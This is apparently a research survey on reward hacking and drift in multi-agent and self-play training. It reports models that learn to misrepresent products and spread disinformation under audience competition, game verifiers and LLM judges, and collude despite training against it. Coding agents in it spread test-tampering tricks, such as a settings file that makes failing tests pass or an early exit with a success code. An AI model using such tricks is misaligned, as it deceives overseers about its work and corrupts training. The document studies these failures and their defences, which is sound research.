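In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), agents compete for approval. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote sales pitches for real products, statements for real political candidates and social media posts about real news. The model wrote two versions of each item, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personas, chose between them. Rejection fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the version that most of them preferred. A second method, text feedback, also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of each version.

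GPT-4o then checked the messages for problems. These are the results for text feedback, where 50% would mean no improvement over the untrained model:

| Task and model | Comparisons won | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
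| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Across both models and both methods, 18 of 20 such measurements rose, even though the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. In one case, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. In another, a model changed the reported death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80.

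The paper's best-known figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, shown in the table as an increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. Most of the changes were far smaller. The abstract also combines results from different models, pairing Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation. This doesn't exaggerate the rise in disinformation, because Llama's was 26.2%.

Deception did not always increase with success. Qwen's misrepresentation rose with almost no gain in sales, and Llama's social media posts won more readers while becoming more accurate. Because the comparison is with the untrained model, some of the change may come from fine-tuning the model on its own text, regardless of which version the audience preferred.

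El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by demographics such as age and income instead of biographies. Approval still rose, as did misrepresentation (by 18.0% on average) and populist rhetoric (by 19.3% on average). Disinformation in elections did not rise on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by 5.7%. The findings on sales claims and populism are therefore more robust than the headline finding on disinformation.

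Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This is very close to the simulated result and good evidence that the persuasive skill transfers. But the simulated audience judged the messages without seeing the source product descriptions or news articles, so an invented detail could win approval and never be caught. Giving some customers the facts, or letting them return a product that doesn't match its description, would reward honesty at least some of the time.

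### Wealth that selects prompts

Scarcity can also improve a group of agents without training the model. In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), all agents run on the same frozen language model and differ only in their prompts, wealth and fixed bids. At each step of a task, the agents that consider themselves relevant enter an auction. The highest bidder acts, pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and collects any reward from the environment.

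Suppose a planner bids 3, an executor 5 and a checker 6, and the correct answer earns 10. The planner pays 3 to the system and receives 5, so it gains 2. The executor gains 1 and the checker gains 4. If the answer is wrong, the checker loses 6 but the other two still profit. Their earnings fall only later, if the checker goes bankrupt and no other agent pays as much to follow them. Over many tasks, credit moves backwards along the chain without the reruns that C3 uses.

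Agents also pay rent. Those with negative wealth disappear, and new agents with corrected prompts replace them. Rich agents produce variants of their own prompts. A newcomer automatically bids just above its competitors the first time it is eligible, so every new prompt gets at least one chance.

On a mathematics test with Llama-3.1-8B, a population of agents limited to short answers rose from 15.9% to 57.0% in its best run, but the average was 43.9%, compared with 51.9% for a single agent without that limit. On financial research, the full system averaged 52.5%, compared with 48.0% without auctions and 26.0% without new agents to replace the bankrupt ones, so replacing bankrupt agents seems to have mattered more than the auctions.

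Wealth here is similar to the advantage in GRPO in that it determines which behaviour becomes more common. But it selects whole prompts instead of changing the model's weights, and Qi and colleagues note that this may limit progress on tasks that need new skills. They suggest training the weights as a next step. An agent trained to increase its wealth would have a direct incentive to exploit the auction, for instance by leaving a task in a state that a later agent will pay for, even if that state is no closer to the answer.

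## How agents exploit scores and tasks they helped to create

Selling useless work to the next bidder in an auction is one form of reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute reward hacking to compressing what designers want into a much simpler score. Very different behaviours can then earn the same reward, and training favours whichever is easiest to produce.

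A policy can exploit a fixed score, such as a set of tests or the savings term in *Agentopia*. It can also exploit another agent's judgement, as a seller does when its customers cannot check its claims, or shape the tasks or data that later train it. The flaws in a fixed score stay the same throughout training, so someone can find and repair them. When the policy writes its own tasks, each update also changes the next tasks, and a small flaw can grow.

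### Exploiting a fixed score

In one logic task, a model is shown trains with coloured cars, some heading east and some west, and must write a rule such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A simple verifier checks only that the answer labels those trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* detects this by renaming the trains and checking the same answer again, since a real rule still works after the names change but a list of names fails. GPT-5-mini used this shortcut 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and 84 times at high.

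The researchers also trained two copies of one model, changing only the verifier. With the simple verifier, the gap between passing answers and real rules began to widen midway through training. The gap stayed near zero when the reward included the renaming check.

Agents can also easily exploit partial credit. *PhysEvolve* (2026) describes a policy that earned an average reward of 0.373 for predicting motion, although none of its answers in 100 rounds was exactly correct. On related problems, it often answered that the object had started at rest or chose the middle of the range of possible values.

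### Exploiting a judge

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics without an answer key. The model judged its own answers, and the reward depended on the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result with true answers. When training continued far beyond that point, the reward kept rising but accuracy dropped sharply, and the solutions filled with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

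A policy can learn to exploit only the weaknesses in a judge that it comes across. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* predicts which exploit a policy will learn first by multiplying how often the policy writes a pattern before training by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Suppose a policy answers with only the words "Thought process:" 2% of the time, and the judge accepts 60% of those answers. A batch of 256 answers contains about three rewarded exploits. A pattern that the policy writes 0.5% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time produces only about one.

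In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy began with the pattern that had the highest product. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only six of them. The researchers had first fine-tuned the policies to write these patterns, which the original model almost never did, so the test shows which exploit a policy adopts first but not how often exploits arise naturally.

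Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. GRPO gives a meaningless answer an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only one of eight answers that the judge accepts, but only +0.58 if it is one of six accepted. A proposer that makes tasks harder can therefore strengthen the incentive to fool the judge.

### A loop with and without a gate

A proposer's reward depends on how well the solver does, and the solver trains on the questions the proposer writes. If the proposer happens to write a question with no definite answer, the solver fails. When the proposer is rewarded for difficulty, that failure earns it a reward, so it writes more questions like it. As these fill the training pool, the solver learns less, and its failures on later questions earn the proposer still more reward.

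In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested what keeps such a loop stable. They used Qwen3-4B-Base in both roles and the type of Absolute Zero puzzle in which the solver predicts a Python program's output. Training started from 32 puzzles and ran for up to 700 steps.

The gate admitted a puzzle to the training pool only if its program gave the same output on two runs, much as in Absolute Zero. Without the gate, every proposal the system could parse entered the pool.

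The solver answered each puzzle 16 times. A truth reward gave an answer 1 if it matched Python's output and 0 otherwise. An agreement reward ignored Python and gave answer $i$

$r_i = k_i/16$

where $k_i$ is the number of answers in the group that matched it, including itself. The proposer earned one minus the solver's accuracy on eight further attempts. Some runs measured that accuracy against Python's output, and others against the answer the proposer had claimed for its own puzzle.

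| Proposer's reference | Solver's reward | Gate | Python accuracy | Accuracy in a simpler language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Python's output | Truth | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Python's output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Python's output | Truth | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Its own claim | Truth | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
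| Python's output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

(In the simpler language, an interpreter supplied the true outputs in place of Python.)

All three gated runs learned to predict Python's output, even when neither role's reward used the true answer. All four ungated runs fell below 0.01, far worse than the untrained model. The same split appeared on two other tests, working out a program's input and writing code.

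### Sixteen identical wrong answers

Take the earlier puzzle in which a program adds the two largest numbers in [4, 9, 2] and returns 13. A careless reader might add all three numbers and get 15. Suppose four of the solver's 16 answers are 13, six are 15, and the other six are all different. The agreement rewards and GRPO's advantages are:

| Answer | Number of rollouts | Reward for each | Advantage |
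|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 4 | 0.25 | +0.17 |
| 15 | 6 | 0.375 | +1.09 |
| Six different answers | 1 each | 0.0625 | −1.21 |

The update pushes much harder towards 15 than towards 13, so 15 becomes more common and earns even more next time. Eventually all 16 rollouts answer 15, and each earns the full reward of 16/16 although none is correct. Every advantage is then zero, so the reward doesn't push the policy away from its mistake. Switching to the truth reward now wouldn't help with this puzzle, because all 16 answers would earn 0 and the advantages would still be zero.

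Pu and colleagues track this failure with the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy. The gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps in both ungated agreement runs. It stayed near zero when the gate was on and the proposer checked against its own claims.

The gate does not stop every shared mistake. It would admit the puzzle above, because that puzzle has a definite answer. The gate probably helps because correct reasoning leads to the same answer each time, while errors tend to produce different answers, so the most common answer to a typical valid puzzle is more likely to be right. If a program crashes or its output varies, there is no correct answer for the rollouts to agree on, and any habit they share can determine the most common answer.

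### Puzzles with no fixed answer

The truth reward gives no credit for a shared mistake, yet both ungated runs that used it also collapsed in Python. Their proposers wrote programs whose output depended on chance or on how the computer displays a number. For example, a program may print a set of words in a different order each time it runs. Even a solver that understands the program perfectly can't predict the order, so it often fails and the proposer gets a higher reward.

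Pu and colleagues say that such puzzles make the reward uninformative. That explains why the solver stopped improving, but it explains less clearly why the solver lost the ability it started with. Lucky guesses may be part of the reason. If one of 16 answers happens to match the recorded output, GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.87 and reinforces whatever reasoning came before it.

A second set of runs used a small language with 15 operators, in which every valid expression gives a single whole number, so outputs can't be ambiguous. For instance, MAX(ADD(x, 2), y) gives 5 when x is 3 and y is 4. Without the gate, the solvers with the truth reward stayed near their starting accuracy of 0.53, while those with the agreement reward fell to 0.38 and 0.18. The agreement reward can therefore cause collapse in either language, while the truth reward failed only in Python, where a program's output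 could be ambiguous.

The improvements in the small language are less certain than the failures. The test had 150 questions, so each score has a standard error of about four percentage points, and the gated runs gained only seven to ten points.

### Why checking the proposer can speed up collapse

In the ungated Python runs, a proposer that used Python's output made a solver that relied on agreement collapse in fewer steps, although one might expect it to steady the solver. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They attribute it to the truth-checked proposer's clean, well-structured programs, which make it easier for the rollouts to converge on one answer. The solver's reward still doesn't depend on whether that answer is correct.

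The evidence for the paradox is a difference in speed between two runs that ended almost equally badly, at 0.002 and 0.007. In the small language, the run with the truth-checked proposer finished higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.18. These results are better evidence that checking the proposer can't protect an unchecked solver than that it generally makes things worse.

### How much a gate can leak

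Pu and colleagues also tested a gate that lets some bad puzzles through. At a leak rate of 20%, each puzzle that fails the check has a one-in-five chance of entering the pool. In these runs, neither role used the true answer.

A leak rate of only 5% raised the gap between reward and true accuracy on training puzzles from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate Python puzzles fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. It was still 0.651 at a 20% leak, but fell to 0.004 at 40%. A broader average that included other kinds of coding test did not show this collapse. At 40% it was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, and it fell below that value only at 70%. A developer who watched only the average could have kept training a model that had lost the skill it was being trained on.

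Opening the gate later didn't help either. One run kept a strict gate for 150 steps and then allowed a 5% leak. Its accuracy at step 450 was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the run that stayed strict. But a run with a 5% leak from the beginning finished at 0.668. Either the timing matters a lot or results vary widely between runs, so the exact thresholds are uncertain.

Even with a perfect gate, the solver improved quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly while it trained on old puzzles, and then stopped improving. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's puzzles entered the pool. Loosening the gate didn't increase that share until training had already collapsed. Pu and colleagues suggest adding tasks from outside instead.

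### Is a gate enough?

Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering tasks matters more for stability than designing rewards. Their results support this for sudden collapse in Python, but the rewards they compared differed only in whether they used the true output. According to the published formula, every version of the proposer received its highest reward for a puzzle that the solver never got right. Absolute Zero gives no reward for such a puzzle, and Choi and colleagues' bug generator loses reward for an invalid bug. Pu and colleagues did not test either kind of reward without filtering tasks.

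*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure that filtering out invalid tasks would not prevent. The proposer wrote theorems in Lean, a language in which a program checks every proof. Over long runs, it learned to write convoluted theorems that had suitable pass rates but taught the solver little. Without a further safeguard, more than 80% of its theorems ended in a list of alternatives joined by "or".

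They repaired the proposer's reward. For each target theorem that the solver couldn't prove, the proposer wrote an easier, related one. A frozen copy of the starting model, called the Guide, then scored the new theorem for relevance and clarity. The proposer earned

$R = R_{\text{solve}} \times R_{\text{guide}}$

where $R_{\text{solve}}$ is one minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the theorem is impossible or among the easiest 30%. A messy theorem that the solver proves once in eight attempts might score 0.875 × 0.2 = 0.175. A clear one that it proves half the time might score 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Because the formula multiplies the scores, difficulty can't make up for poor quality.

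A curve fitted to the results levels off 7% higher with this method than with reinforcement learning alone. After 200 rounds, the trained seven-billion-weight model had solved more of the 3,323 target theorems than a 671-billion-weight model did with four attempts at each. The comparison favours the smaller model because it had practised on those same theorems throughout training. The experiment shows that a proposer can degrade even when every accepted proof is correct.

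An agreement reward can also fail on a fixed set of valid tasks. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 7,500 mathematics problems and rewarded answers that matched the majority. A gate like Pu and colleagues' would have admitted all of these problems, but accuracy still fell sharply after improving at first, and eventually a model gave the same final answer to whole batches of different problems.

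Ye and colleagues changed the update as well as the reward. They gave each answer a reward equal to its share of the votes, with some extra votes from comparing pairs of solutions, but left the final answer's tokens out of the update. The policy could then raise its reward only by changing the reasoning that led to the answer. Training became stable, and Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.3% on nine benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on true answers. Training with ordinary majority voting averaged 41.4% at its best checkpoint before the collapse.

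The starting model matters too. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small model on competition problems where its majority answer was almost always wrong. The model's answers became nearly unanimous while its accuracy fell to zero. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in majority-vote rewards share a component across a batch. If they don't, many wrong votes may largely cancel out in the update.

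A strict gate therefore seems necessary wherever a proposer can write tasks with no definite answer. It was sufficient in the loops Pu and colleagues ran, but is not for self-play in general.

### What a gate could be in a society

The Python gate checks that a task has one definite answer by running a program twice. A task like "Settle the quarrel between the baker and the miller" has no single answer and no program to run, but designers of a simulated society can still do part of this checking in other ways.

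The simplest safeguard is to admit only tasks whose outcome the simulated world records. If the task is to repay the miller 40 coins by Friday, the gate can check that the debt exists and that the baker has some way of earning the money in time. SpyRL gets a definite answer by hiding a fact that the environment records. Where a judge has to score a conversation, designers could have it scored several times, with the names swapped or by different judges, and reject the task if the verdict changes. This would remove vague tasks, but not those on which the judges all make the same mistake.

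*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) tests the scoring instructions. A proposer writes medical tasks, each with a weighted list of criteria. An adversary that can see the criteria then writes an honest answer and a useless one designed to score well. A repair step keeps the criteria that favour the better answer, and the adversary attacks the revised list. In a quarrel between a baker and a miller over a debt, for example, the useless answer might be a warm apology that leaves the debt unpaid. If it scores as well as a real settlement, the criteria need more work.

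A gate that relies on a language model can also fail silently. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), a judge was instructed to reward a training set for covering many different tasks and penalise it if a few tasks dominated. The deployed judge never applied the penalty and produced no error. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed more generally that agent-written training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model.

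Developers should therefore measure how many bad tasks a gate admits. In Pu and colleagues' experiment, bad tasks leaked through at random, but a proposer could learn which ones a particular judge lets through. So a society of agents could probably tolerate less leakage than the 20% that Python accuracy withstood.

### How reward hacking spreads between coding agents

One agent's ways of cheating can also spread to other agents through shared work. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) first created agents that cheat. They trained small open models on documents about how testing software works, then on hard programming tasks for 500 steps of GRPO. The reward came from tests that the submitted files could tamper with.

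Two of the resulting models became the sources of reference submissions. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly added a settings file that made failed tests appear to pass. Gemma-3-12B mostly made the program exit with a success signal before the tests had finished. Clean coding models then received up to ten passing submissions from one source, all for other tasks. The researchers counted a new submission as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter evaluator.

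These are the shares of submissions that were hacks after ten examples:

| Clean model | Settings-file examples | Early-exit examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The settings file probably spread further because it looks like a normal part of a test setup, while a bare exit command looks out of place. Rates may be low because a weak model can't reproduce the trick or because a strong one declines to.

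GPT-5.5's low rate also depended on giving it only one attempt. When GPT-5.5 could revise its code after seeing the test results, it produced a hack in 24.9% of the cases where its first attempt had failed.

The researchers next formed chains in which each clean model learned from the previous one's passing code. On easier tasks, honest solutions generally reduced the share of hacks. On hard tasks, some chains kept hacking after the original source of the hacks was gone. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the early-exit trick became more common, and the comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive.

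A simple formula shows why difficulty matters. When hacks are rare, each step in the chain multiplies their share of passing code by about

$\mathcal{R} = k\theta/u$

Here $k$ is the number of examples, $\theta$ is the chance that a model copies the hack after seeing one hacked example among them, and $u$ is its success rate when it sees none. With five examples, a 10% chance of copying and a 25% success rate, $\mathcal{R}$ is 2, so the share of hacks doubles. If the success rate is 80% instead, $\mathcal{R}$ is about 0.63 and the hacks die out.

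Hacks also spread through written plans. When the Qwen source wrote the plan and both sides could revise after each failure, Llama-3.3-70B produced at least one hack on 40.9% of the problems and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 13.5%. With a clean planner, no model did so on more than 1% of the problems. Several orchestrators also assigned more work to a cheating coder than to its clean counterpart, because the cheating coder's record of passed tests looked better.

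The clean models' weights did not change in these experiments. But if a training environment scored their code with the same faulty tests, the copied hacks would receive full reward, and training would reinforce behaviour that began in another agent.

### The Alignment Tipping Process

Agents can also drift away from their training because of what they see succeed. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) studied agents whose weights again stayed fixed, but whose prompts included a growing history of past actions and rewards.

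In one experiment, an agent could solve mathematics problems directly at a cost of 0.2 or use a coding tool at a cost of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Each round added easy problems to the history, and the researchers then tested the agent on hard ones. After five rounds, the results had changed as follows:

| Model | Tool use on hard problems | Accuracy on hard problems |
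|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% to 24.8% | 54.8% to 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO to use the tool | 57.3% to 17.2% | 59.2% to 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% to 47.1% | 32.5% to 25.5% |

This seems to be a mistaken generalisation more than reward hacking. Using the tool reduces the reward by an extra 0.5, and a correct answer to a hard problem earns 5, so using it increases the expected reward whenever it raises the chance of success by more than ten percentage points. The agents had learned from easy problems that the tool was a waste, and they applied that lesson to hard problems, where it was often wrong.

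In a second experiment, which is closer to a society, eight agents chose whether to collude in each of three rounds. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. All the agents saw the results of each round before the next one began.

When collusion needed four agents to succeed, 76.8% of untrained Qwen3-8B agents colluded at the start. GRPO training against collusion reduced this to 35.7%, but the rate climbed over the following rounds. In one published game, the number of trained agents colluding rose from five to seven, then to all eight. When collusion needed six or eight agents, early attempts failed and collusion fell, often to nearly zero. Whether the effect of training lasted therefore depended heavily on the first round's outcome.

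Han and colleagues argue that existing training offers little protection against this drift, but one of their experiments was more hopeful. Groups of agents bargained over a number that some were supposed to raise and others to lower. Over six rounds, untrained agents increasingly moved it the wrong way, especially when their side was outnumbered. Agents trained on examples of staying in role rarely moved it the wrong way in any round.

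### Which defences help

Most defences depend on some evidence that the policy can't influence. A held-out check is a test that never contributes to the reward, like Hu and colleagues' stricter evaluator. It has to measure something close to the skill being trained, because the broad average in *Survive or Collapse* didn't show a complete loss of accuracy. Moving a better check into the reward can remove a known exploit, as the renaming test did for the trains, but developers then need a different held-out check for auditing.

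Tying even a small part of the reward to the truth can help a lot. Rentschler and Roberts largely prevented the late collapse by giving their judge the correct answer for 1% of prompts. With 10%, accuracy stayed stable. In a simulated society, people or the world's records could settle a similar share of the judged outcomes, although the experiment covered only school mathematics. The Qwen team likewise based part of the reward for *Qwen-AgentWorld* on fixed rules, after its environment model learned to praise its own output to the judge.

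Adding more judges is less reliable. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the scores of four different models, and the policy still found formulaic arguments that most of them accepted. A stronger judge may delay the problem, since *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that, within a model family, policies exploited weaker judges faster. What the judge sees also matters. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, separate reviewers blocked most hacks, but most reviewers approved more hacks when they could see that the code had passed the ordinary tests. The reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions. Asking coders to review their own work reduced hacking in every model tested, though most models still produced some hacks.

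Outside tasks can keep a proposer from drifting. *CompassPlay* (2026) calculates the update that a proposed task would cause and compares it with the update from a fixed set of outside problems. The proposer gets a higher reward when the two updates point in similar directions. In the coding experiments, the proposer's prompt leaves out the outside problems, since a proposer that could see them might get the reward by copying them.

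Developers can also monitor the gap between average reward and true accuracy. In the leak experiments, this gap gave an early warning, jumping from 0.16 to 0.44 while accuracy on separate puzzles had barely changed. Where no program can determine the true accuracy, people would have to check a random sample. A sample of 100 outcomes measures accuracy to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to detect a jump of that size. The warning is useful only if developers act on it before all the rollouts end in the same wrong answer. After that, the practical remedy is to return to an earlier checkpoint.
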